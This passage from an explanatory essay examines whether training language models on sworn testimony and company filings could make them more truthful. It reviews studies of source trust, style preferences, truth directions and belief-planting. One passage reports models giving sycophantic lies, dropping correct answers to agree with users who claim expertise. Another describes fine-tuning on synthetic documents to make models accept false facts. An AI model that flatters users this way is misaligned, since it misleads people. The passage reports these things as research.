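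Securities law narrows the gap further by requiring companies to disclose many things whether they are good or bad, but it doesn't close it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not disclosed a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened its oil storage business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, even where other rules required the company to speak. They can still sue over half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules.

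Much of the misconduct that comes to light consists of omissions. Dyck and colleagues describe a set of alleged securities frauds in which 35 per cent of the cases involved failing to disclose an underlying legal violation. In their example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. Sotheby's had committed no accounting violation, so a model trained on its accounts would have learned correct figures but a wrong idea of how the company made its money.

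Penalties can also lead companies to include too many warnings. A company risks almost nothing by adding an unnecessary warning but may lose the protection of the safe harbour if it omits a necessary one, so annual reports warn about nearly everything that could go wrong. These warnings can obscure what has already gone wrong. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that its filings had presented the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk when the company knew it had already happened. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges.

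Repeating last year's wording is often safest for a company, because lawyers have already approved it. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared successive reports from US companies and found that those which changed their wording substantially later earned lower returns than those which mostly repeated it. The changes contained the news, particularly the bad news. Next-token training gives more weight to text that recurs, so it would give the most weight to the passages with the least news. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but a paragraph with a new date and one altered clause is harder to detect.

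Witnesses also have safe phrases, such as "I do not recall", which is a lie only if the witness does recall, and a prosecutor would have to prove that they did. Lawyers also tell witnesses to answer the question and volunteer nothing. Under cross-examination, the opposing lawyer often states the whole proposition and the witness only says yes or no, so much of the factual content of a transcript comes from people who are not under oath. Good counts of how often witnesses answer in these ways are hard to find, and the frequency likely depends on the type of case and the skill of the lawyers.

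Coverage is easier to measure than accuracy, and it is narrow. In fiscal 2025, 96 per cent of the people for whom the U.S. Sentencing Commission had guideline details received credit for accepting responsibility. This credit usually follows a guilty plea, so most of these cases probably produced no trial testimony. The cases that reach trial are those in which the two sides disagree about what happened. Company filings come from businesses and funds that raise money from the public, so they leave out most of what small firms, charities and households do.

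Many everyday subjects hardly appear in any of these documents, probably including most of those covered by the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On the accuracy view, pretraining on the documents would therefore do little to raise a model's TruthfulQA score, even if every statement in them were true.

### Why errors outnumber their corrections

When someone does correct an accountable document, the correction may never become as widespread as the error. People copy, quote and cite the original from the day it appears. The correction comes out later, usually as a short separate notice, and hardly anyone amends the copies. If a training set contains an error 20 times and the corrected version once, in otherwise identical passages, a model that predicts this text well will give the corrected version a probability of about 5 per cent.

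Gracia looked for this pattern in public training datasets, beginning with European Union law. The EU corrects a published act by issuing a corrigendum, a notice that gives the correct wording but leaves the original publication unchanged. EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts for training language models, still contained the error in 1,989 of the 2,082 passages that Gracia could test. The French version of one directive, on the working hours of road transport workers, gives the minimum time employers must keep records as one year instead of two.

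Many of these errors are trivial. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, which are the most debatable, leaves 20. Most of the errors had not spread widely either. Gracia found 124 of 1,764 corrected errors in a large collection of French and Italian web pages, mostly on sites that the EU doesn't run. For internet technical standards, the figure was 60 of 2,321, and only two of those 60 errors also had their corrected text in a page collected after somebody had reported the error. These are minimum counts, so the true figures are probably higher.

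Retracted papers persist in a similar way. Gracia searched for 38,422 of them in peS2o, a collection of academic papers that forms part of the Dolma training dataset, and estimates that about 12,200 are there. For 79 per cent of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection indicated that the journal had retracted the paper. But peS2o contains roughly 40 million papers, so the retracted ones Gracia found are only about three in every 10,000. Removing them all would be sensible but would probably change little, except on narrow topics where a single retracted study provides much of the evidence. Health and biology are more exposed, since nearly half of the retracted papers Gracia searched for in those fields were in the collection.

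Later papers spread the same findings further. Of 397 retracted papers in another random sample, 53 per cent had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210. Of 24 citations that Gracia's checks confirmed, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted results. This sample is too small to give a rate, but the citations illustrate how a claim can survive in text whose authors were not at fault.

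It is less clear whether these errors affect what models say. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, without giving them the documents. In 57 per cent of answers, the models gave neither the correct version nor the erroneous one. Among the rest, 45 per cent gave the erroneous version, about what guessing would produce. Gracia also found that a model trained on legal text showed no greater preference for the errors than the general model it was built from. The errors are in the datasets, but the experiment doesn't trace the models' mistakes to them.

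The more useful result may be that the larger models could use labels to identify corrections. When the models saw both versions of a passage side by side, they chose the corrected one 53 per cent of the time. When each version also carried its date and the later one carried the word "corrigendum", the four larger models chose correctly in at least 99 per cent of cases. This test was easy because the label more or less gave away the answer, and it tested labels in a question, not in training text.

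All of these numbers warrant some caution because an AI model did nearly all the reading and classification, several of the study's own checks failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools of this kind. The EU figure also depends on a search rule that Gracia revised after the first version did badly.

### Telling lies from truth by wording

If lies in testimony were worded differently from true statements, a model might learn to discount them even without knowing the facts. Researchers have tried to train computers to detect lies using real court transcripts, and the main difficulty is knowing which statements were lies.

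The best-known collection has 121 clips from public trials in the United States, 61 of them labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb, 2026) reports that the labels came from the outcomes of the trials. If a jury convicted a defendant who had denied the crime, the denial would count as a lie. A program that learns to reproduce such labels is partly learning what juries believe. If a jury convicted an innocent person, the program would learn to label a true denial deceptive.

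Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested 13 language models on the transcripts of these clips, using a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing would get about 50. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, with 84.6, after seeing four labelled examples similar to each clip. But the test set was a tenth of 121 clips, or only about a dozen, so one clip could move the score by several points. When the researchers repeated the test on 10 different splits of the data, GPT-4o averaged 78.1, and two smaller models that had scored above 77 after training on the clips fell to about 62.

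GPT-4o's 78 is well above chance, but it was the best result from many combinations of models and prompts, and the model may have read about some of the trials, which were public. On a larger collection of 2,147 statements from 35 Italian criminal hearings, GPT-4o scored no higher than 66, and the best model of any kind reached 72. The researchers had left out statements labelled uncertain, which a real transcript would contain. People generally do no better. In the studies that Samaradiwakara and colleagues cite, they were right between 54 and 60 per cent of the time.

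Trial outcomes are a poor guide to what a witness believed, so Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected their own data. They asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted its author's belief, regardless of whether the statement was true. The usual verbal signs of lying were almost unrelated to deception in both the German and the English texts. Models that did well on older collections scored close to chance on the new one. Some signs helped a little in the older collections, but they differed between collections, which suggests that they reflected quirks in how researchers had gathered the texts.

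These were low-stakes writing exercises. A defendant facing prison might show more signs of lying, but also has more reason to rehearse and a lawyer to help. The verbal signs that Velutharambath and colleagues tested include hedging, vague expressions and fewer uses of "I". Careful lawyers encourage similar habits in honest clients, so a model that treated these signs as evidence of lying would distrust a lot of true testimony. To find the false statements in a transcript, the model would need to compare it with other accounts of the same events, which don't exist for most witnesses.

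## Whether models learn which sources to believe

A false sentence in a transcript usually looks much like a true one, but a model is also trained on a lot of other text about the same people and events. If company filings mostly agree with that text and message-board posts mostly don't, training could teach the model to give more weight to the next filing. The source view depends on something like this happening.

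A language model can "trust" a source in two ways. When its prompt contains two conflicting documents, each with a named source, the model may answer in line with one of them. This does not change the model's weights, and the effect ends with the conversation. Alternatively, training may store one source's claims more firmly than another's, so that they appear later in answers to questions that mention no source. Pretraining on accountable text would have to work in this second way, but most studies of recent models look at sources in the prompt.

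### Learning a source's track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on training directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a dataset of 4,000 famous people with six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random string, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and wrote definitions linking the strings to the names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and so meant nothing to the model beforehand.

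The experiment then went as follows:

1. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model trained on definitions and, separately, on questions with answers. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named: xyz was Cleopatra, and xyz was a queen. When it had the unreliable tag, the answers fitted somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings, some with each tag. There were no questions and answers, so the tags were the only clue to which definitions deserved belief.
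3. The researchers asked the model questions about the new strings and counted correct answers, treating all the new definitions as true.

The model answered more questions correctly about strings whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with new random strings and a new division of the people. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed what the model learned from later text, though nobody designed it to.

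The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string. But on that test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen led to better answers than definitions with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. When they merged the two stages into one, definitions with the reliable tag led to better answers. The unexplained result matters for accountable text because a developer wants to know whether a model absorbs such text better than ordinary unmarked text. The two-stage experiment shows only that the model absorbed reliable-looking claims better than unreliable-looking ones, which could happen if it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag.

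The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because the task requires knowing facts about figures such as Cleopatra. It also grew as the tags more reliably indicated which definitions were correct, and vanished when they did so only half the time. When each tag was a correct guide for 95 per cent of people, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in its training contradicted the false definitions. A model can therefore learn the rare errors of a source with a very good record. This is a concern for company filings, because their rare errors tend to be the important ones.

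The effect also depended on word order. On the direct test, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, after both the tag and the random string, and it disappeared when the tag came last. These models process text from left to right, so a label that follows a claim cannot affect how the model processes the claim. If the tag result carries over to real documents, a certificate attached to an annual report, like John Mackey's, would do little to mark the figures before it as reliable, and the model would need some sign of reliability nearer the beginning.

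An earlier experiment used a much larger model and an easier task. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When TechNews had agreed with the unattributed text every time, the model gave TechNews's version in 98 per cent of cases. It did so in 100 per cent of cases at 90 per cent agreement, 92 per cent at 75 per cent agreement, and 60 per cent when both outlets had agreed with the unattributed text equally often.

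These scores aren't necessarily stronger evidence than the tag results, because a model that always gives its most likely answer needs only a slight preference for TechNews to choose it nearly every time. The model also only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get it to act on the more reliable outlet's description, for instance by answering in German, early results were inconclusive.

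*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as the model inferring a source's reliability to explain the rest of its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found evidence of a less deliberate process inside Pythia. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state while it processed a question about a string. With the standard word order, the classifier failed to identify which tag had come with the string's definition. The tag had therefore probably already affected how training stored the claim, rather than the model recalling the source and deciding whether to rely on it. The researchers suspect that this is related to how training in small batches pulls related updates in the same direction. The effect weakened with larger batches, but so did everything else the model learned, so they could not be sure.

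### Style as a guide to the source

A model would usually have to recognise testimony and filings by their style, because they do not all open with the same tag. There is evidence that style affects what models learn. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birthdays, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. They wrote the two biographies in different styles, with five versions of each. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on these biographies, they compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts. A score of 50 per cent means that neither style had an advantage.

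Models preferred newspaper style to novels by 64 to 36 and to social media posts by 61 to 39. They preferred correct spelling to bad spelling by about 60 to 40, and showed no preference between newspaper and scientific style. They still preferred the newspaper versions when the test statements read like a novel, so the preference wasn't simply a match between the training text and the test. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

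Li and colleagues also investigated where such preferences come from. They attributed conflicting stories to two groups of invented newspapers, then added unattributed text that agreed with one group more often. The model came to favour that group's stories, even about new people who appeared in no other text. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the added text agreed equally often with newspapers and novels, and the model favoured novels when nine-tenths of the added text agreed with them.

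This supports the source view, because the models learned something about a source on one set of facts and applied it to others. But they learned how often the source agreed with other text, which is a good measure of accuracy only if the other text is accurate. If most passages about broken mirrors say they bring seven years of bad luck, an author who correctly denies it has a poor record on mirrors. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which the next section explains, relies on a similar pattern in the training text. Accountable authors could still have a good record on subjects where most people are right, such as dates and geography. On many subjects that only they write about, such as a small company's debts, there may be no other text to agree with.

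These were all fine-tuning experiments on invented facts. Pretraining uses far more text, and its style, subject and accuracy vary together in messier ways. Li and colleagues say they did not test their explanation in pretraining because of the cost.

### From reliable authors to a reliable persona

A developer who adds filings to pretraining would want the model to become more truthful about health and history, not just accounting. Joshi and colleagues, who proposed that reliable authors form a shared persona, looked for signs of one in Alpaca, an assistant model that answered 39 per cent of a set of TruthfulQA questions truthfully. They trained a simple classifier on Alpaca's internal state before it began each answer to predict whether the answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65 per cent, compared with roughly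 46 per cent for always predicting a false answer.

So the question alone gave some indication of whether the answer would be true. Joshi and colleagues took this as evidence that the model infers a reliable or unreliable persona from the question, although they thought the signal probably came from the question's style or a false assumption it contained. Differences between topics did not explain the whole result, since the classifier beat random guessing in all but one of the six largest categories. If the persona explanation is right, a casually worded question about a superstition may lead the model to give a worse answer than it could.

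The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to four-fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers to the same questions cut it to 10 per cent. Human judges were stricter, but by their ratings the share still rose from 32 to 58 per cent with truthful training answers and fell to 7 per cent with false ones. The facts in the training questions did not answer the test questions, and truthfulness also rose in categories left out of training entirely. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four-fifths.

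As a control, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MS MARCO, a set of search engine queries. These questions have correct answers but few popular wrong ones, so training on them should improve general question answering without strengthening a truthful persona. Truthfulness fell from 38 to 24 per cent after TriviaQA and stayed at 38 per cent after MS MARCO. Training on correct answers was not enough to make the model more truthful, which a simple accuracy view does not easily explain.

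However, some of the gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, because the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer there. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect on these questions, lowering truthfulness to 31 per cent. This suggests that a model can learn a general habit of answering falsely from a small amount of bad text, but the evidence that it can learn a general habit of answering truthfully is weaker.

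Joshi and colleagues then used an artificial dataset to test what the training text must be like for a persona to form. They trained a small network from scratch on equations, each labelled with its author. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an invented sign might truly mean addition, but some authors used it for subtraction. In one version, two authors were nearly always right about all four operators and a third was nearly always wrong. In the other, each of these three authors was right about only two operators, with little overlap between them. Four more authors wrote equations with only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the network predicted for them on the fourth.

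When the training text included the consistently truthful pair, the network predicted true answers for a new author who had been truthful so far, and false answers for one who had been untruthful. Without the pair, this pattern no longer held. The network predicted false answers even for the most truthful new author, because the established author most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operator. The training text contained the true meaning of every operator in both cases, but without the pair, it had no group of authors who connected the true answers to one another.

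The researchers also found that the network's internal state encoded both the true and the false answer, whichever author the network was imitating. When it imitated the most truthful of the four further authors, for example, a classifier could recover the true answer from that state in every case and the false one in 79 per cent of cases. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one. If large models work similarly, extra training could make them more truthful by changing which answer they select, without teaching them new facts.

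### Do witnesses, accountants and scientists belong together?

Testimony and company filings appeared in none of these experiments, so whether their authors would form one persona is a matter of judgement. Scientists and accountants both give exact figures, refer to other documents and write formally. Newspaper and scientific style tied in the experiment by Li and colleagues, which suggests that models can treat different formal genres much alike.

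Witnesses speak in fragments, answer questions one at a time and often say only yes or no, so a transcript may look more like an interview, or the dialogue in a novel, than like an annual report. A model that favours formal prose might therefore give testimony less weight than a press release, even though witnesses can be imprisoned for lying and publicists usually can't.

Another difficulty is that accountants, witnesses and scientists mostly write about different subjects. In the arithmetic experiment, a persona formed when truthful authors were right about the same things, but not when each was right only about their own subject. Real documents resemble the second case imperfectly, since those authors were wrong outside their subjects, while an accountant simply doesn't write about biology. Some documents also connect the groups. Drug companies describe trial results in their filings as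 well as in journals, and scientists testify as expert witnesses. It is unclear how many such connections a model would need to form a shared persona.

Several small clusters may be more likely than one large one. Joshi and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, having found that their classifier did much better on economics than on stereotypes. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences among journals depended heavily on the subject. When choosing between papers for a seminar, models chose the one labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96 per cent of the time if the subject was health and 19 per cent if it was computer vision. This is sensible, but a developer who wants filings to make a model more truthful about superstitions needs the effect to carry across subjects.

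### Sources named in the prompt

Models do distinguish between kinds of source when the prompt names them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. One table might list a person's nationality as one thing and a second table as another. The models had to choose, first with no sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, named individual or social media user. The measure of preference was

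probability of an answer with the sources − probability of the same answer without them.

If a model's probability for an answer rises from 50 to 65 per cent when the answer is attributed to a government agency and the rival answer to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both institutional sources over both kinds of individual.

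Repetition overturned this ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it, a shift of about 30 points on average. It made little difference whether the second copy came from the same user or a different one. But when Schuster and colleagues listed two users as the source of a single table, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The models were responding to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. Telling them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and giving it a similar instruction removed up to 79 per cent of the repetition effect.

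This ranking does not measure whether penalties for error affect how much models trust a source. The facts were invented, so neither answer was correct, and the government agencies faced no stated consequences for error. A sworn witness would count as an individual, and models ranked individuals low. Schuster and colleagues tested academic titles, which had a slight effect, but they did not test oaths.

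The models' preferences among sources may not have come from pretraining. Khan and colleagues found that two assistants built on the same Llama base model, but post-trained differently, had markedly different preferences. The preferences were also not always sensible. Models often treated a news outlet differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year, even though both give the same information.

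A model can also identify a source as untrustworthy and still use it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) present a benchmark for what they call media literacy. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. Every prompt included a warning to ignore untrustworthy sources. In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, so the tested model should have declined to answer. In another, a good and a bad source gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using anything from the bad source. The table gives the error rates when the bad source was 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire, and any good source was Britannica.

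| Model | 4chan is the only source | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| o3 | 99% | 1% | 41% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica over 4chan, yet it repeated 4chan's figure 99 per cent of the time when it had no better source. When asked, all the models could correctly say which sources were more reliable. Schuster and colleagues similarly found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated judgement of credibility significantly contradicted its choice between conflicting facts. Asking a model whether sworn testimony is more reliable than gossip would therefore reveal little about how it uses either.

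Style probably accounts for some of the success on contradictions. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated that task with real news articles, pairing Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserting a small factual conflict into each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from an average of 9 per cent on the invented documents to 24 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose from 20 to 29 per cent. They suggest the task was harder because both articles read like news. They also point out that developers usually pretrain models on documents with no record of where they came from, which leaves style as the main clue. Some developers have tried attaching web addresses to documents during pretraining.

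The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Models that reason at length before answering already made far fewer errors when sources conflicted. But reasoning about a source in the prompt does not change what a model learned in pretraining, when it could not reason about who was speaking.

### How far prompt results carry over to training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment that separates how a model uses reliability tags while reading from how the tags affect its later learning. They placed each definition directly before its question, so the model could read both together. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, including for new strings. The effect on later learning did not appear, because the model no longer had to store the definitions.

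Work on planting false facts in models also suggests that a model can go along with a statement in its prompt without treating it as something it knows. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model treat any false fact in its prompt the way it treats facts from pretraining. This took fine-tuning on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document headed by the false fact it was based on. The resulting model came close to one trained on a single false fact in some tests and fell short in others, though it improved as the number of training facts grew.

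Tests that name no source come closer to measuring what a model learned in pretraining. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) proposes one. It defines trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial matters. This overlaps with truthfulness but isn't identical to it, since trusted publishers make mistakes. The publishers used in the test were fact-checking organisations that must pass a yearly assessment of their methods and fairness, so they face at least a mild professional penalty for poor work.

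The researchers collected 20,871 claims that these organisations had checked, such as an Indian rumour that writing on banknotes makes them invalid. About 14,000 had a clear verdict of true or false. The researchers asked three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model whether each claim was true, giving only the date and country as context. Because most of the claims were false, they averaged each model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. The smallest model scored 51 per cent, the middle one 72 per cent and the largest 80 per cent.

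The smallest model rejected nearly every claim. Between the middle and largest models, accuracy on true claims rose from 67 to 83 per cent, but accuracy on false claims stayed at 77 per cent. Bashlovkina and colleagues did not try to find out why a model agrees with a fact-checker. The model may have given fact-checkers' articles extra weight in training, or it may have learned the same facts from Wikipedia. Distinguishing these explanations would require training one model with the articles and another without them.

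## How training text shapes a model's sense of what is true

Besides teaching a model whom to believe, training text could change how the model internally separates true claims from false ones, whoever makes them. Researchers can partly observe this separation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In many models, the activations for true statements differ from those for false ones along a consistent direction. If training on accountable text made true and false statements differ more clearly along this truth direction, the model might become more truthful even on subjects that the text never mentions.

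### Finding a truth direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a fairly standard procedure on several small models. Their main one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect simple statements that are known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
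2. Run each statement through the model and record one layer's activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Find the direction that best separates the two groups. The simplest way is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Poulis and colleagues instead fitted a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each activation.
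4. Score new statements by how far along this direction they lie, preferably using statements about something else.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation matters. The midpoint between the groups is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.8, 5) differs from the midpoint by (0.8, 4) and scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 4 = 1.6. Because the score is above zero, the statement counts as true.

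The fourth step matters most, because a classifier can separate its training statements for the wrong reason. Poulis and colleagues trained a classifier on positive statements, and in layers 4 to 10 it labeled almost all negated statements the wrong way round. It had probably learned something like whether a city and a country belong together, which gives the wrong answer for "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic and counting, a usable direction appeared only in later layers, and classifiers did worse on statements that took more steps to check.

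The direction could also reflect only wording, which would support the style view. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examined this possibility for a well-known result by Marks and Tegmark. They had found a direction using statements about cities, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish translations. It was right 96 and 99 per cent of the time in two sizes of Llama 2. A classifier that saw only the words of the same statements scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so in this case the direction reflected more than vocabulary. But all of these statements were short and plain, so they can't show whether a model would represent a false claim in legal prose as truer than a true one in slang.

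Other tests have found that the direction carries over to some kinds of truth but not others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama-3.3-70B. A classifier trained on any one of these worked well on the rest. But it mostly failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Its score on these was about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that training on one subject tends to find a mixture of the two.

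Post-training also influences these directions. Classifiers trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the post-trained version.

### Steering a model along the direction

If a model uses its truth direction when it writes, adding a multiple of that direction to its activations should make its answers more accurate. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on statements about which languages people speak. Putting two false statements before the test statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. They then took the difference between the model's average activations for true and false statements, and added three times that difference to the activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability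 of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the model must already have stored many of the answers.

Ying and colleagues got weaker results on 1,024 general factual questions. Steering a smaller Llama model along specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by roughly 5 per cent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by roughly 7 per cent. Steering had little effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a by-product of the specialised ones, and that the model may not use it to produce answers. If so, training text could give a model a clearer general sense of truth without making its statements more truthful.

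"Truth" also has a limited meaning here. Ravfogel and colleagues describe what models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. This matches the truth about the capital of France, but if 70 of 100 passages about broken mirrors say they bring bad luck, a model might encode the superstition as true. The results on fiction fit this reading. Directions that Ying and colleagues found using facts about the real world also classified statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and these statements, like real facts, are consistent across texts.

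### Why predicting text rewards tracking truth

Models develop a truth direction without being designed to, so something about next-token training must produce it. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second. The idea resembles the persona explanation, but it doesn't require unreliable authors to have a recognisable style.

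The analysis uses artificial examples made of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, each a single token, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a share r of the examples, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random picks from a list of A possible attributes. The question is how well a model can predict the fourth token if it has memorised all the correct attributes.

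A model that ignores whether the first attribute was correct can do no better than to give the correct second attribute a probability of r + (1 − r)/A, and each wrong one (1 − r)/A. A model that checks the first attribute knows which kind of example it is reading. If the first was correct, it can predict the second with certainty and has a loss of zero. If the first was wrong, it can only guess, at a loss of log₂ A bits. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2.) Its average loss is therefore (1 − r) log₂ A. As A grows, the advantage of checking approaches

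H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

This quantity is the binary entropy of r, which measures how uncertain a reader is about whether an example is true before reading it. With r = 0.9, a model that doesn't check loses an extra 0.15 bits on each true example, because it assigned a 10% probability to the example being false. On each false example, it loses an extra 3.32 bits, because it assigned only that 10% to the correct outcome. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. With r = 0.5, the advantage of checking is 1 bit, the largest possible. With r = 0.99, it is only 0.08 bits.

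### Less to gain in a more accurate corpus

Ravfogel and colleagues do not apply this calculation to the choice of training text, but it implies a drawback of using statements made under accountability. Text that is almost entirely true provides less training incentive for a model to represent truth than a mix of true and false text does. Raising the share of true statements from half to 99 per cent would remove 92 per cent of that incentive.

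Realistic changes would be smaller. If extra filings raised the true share from 70 to 80 per cent, the advantage would drop from 0.88 to 0.72 bits. If most of the original text were false, adding true text would increase the advantage, for example from 0.72 to 1 bit if the true share rose from 20 to 50 per cent. These shares are invented, and the formula assumes that each example is either wholly true or wholly random. But it suggests that a model learns to tell truth from falsehood by seeing both, so a developer might do better to keep message boards and add filings than to replace the boards entirely.

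The experiments also show that a weak incentive can be enough for a truth direction to form. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on data in which 99 per cent of the examples were true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. When 99.9 per cent of the examples were true, where the incentive is only about 0.01 bits, the direction took longer to form. It failed to form only when every example was true.

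In a simplified network, the direction appeared even then, as a side effect of how the network stored facts. This network gave equal weight to all the tokens it had processed. For "the capital of France", it added a signal for its stored answer, Paris. It then subtracted the signal for the attribute given in the text. The two signals cancelled out if that attribute was Paris, but both remained if it was Rome. The network then rescaled its activations to a standard length. Less signal remained after a true statement, so rescaling strengthened the signal for the next answer and made the network more confident. This process does not require any false statements in the training text.

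The fully trained network could learn which tokens to use. With only true examples, it learned to ignore the first subject and attribute because they had no bearing on the second pair, so it never compared the two pairs. No large collection of testimony or filings is perfectly accurate, so a very accurate corpus is more likely to delay learning this comparison than to prevent it.

The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on real text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined versions of it saved during pretraining. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the share of test facts it could complete rose from under 1 per cent to 88 per cent. Over the same period, a classifier's ability to tell whether the preceding statements were true rose from no better than guessing to 0.83 on the same scale as before. The two improved together, with no clear gap between memorising facts and separating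 true statements from false ones. The researchers also found no sign that rescaling produced the separation in Pythia, so the small networks show one way a truth direction can arise, but it may not be the usual one.

None of these studies compares truth directions between models pretrained on different real text, so they don't show whether accountable text makes a difference. A direct test would pretrain one model with a large share of filings and another with a large share of message-board posts about the same companies. Researchers could then use plain statements to find a truth direction in each model, and test it on true claims in casual language and false claims in formal language. The source view would gain support if the model trained on filings separated true claims from false ones more cleanly in both kinds of language. If that model classified false claims in formal language as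 true, it would have learned to recognize style rather than truth.

### Whether falsehoods cluster in real documents

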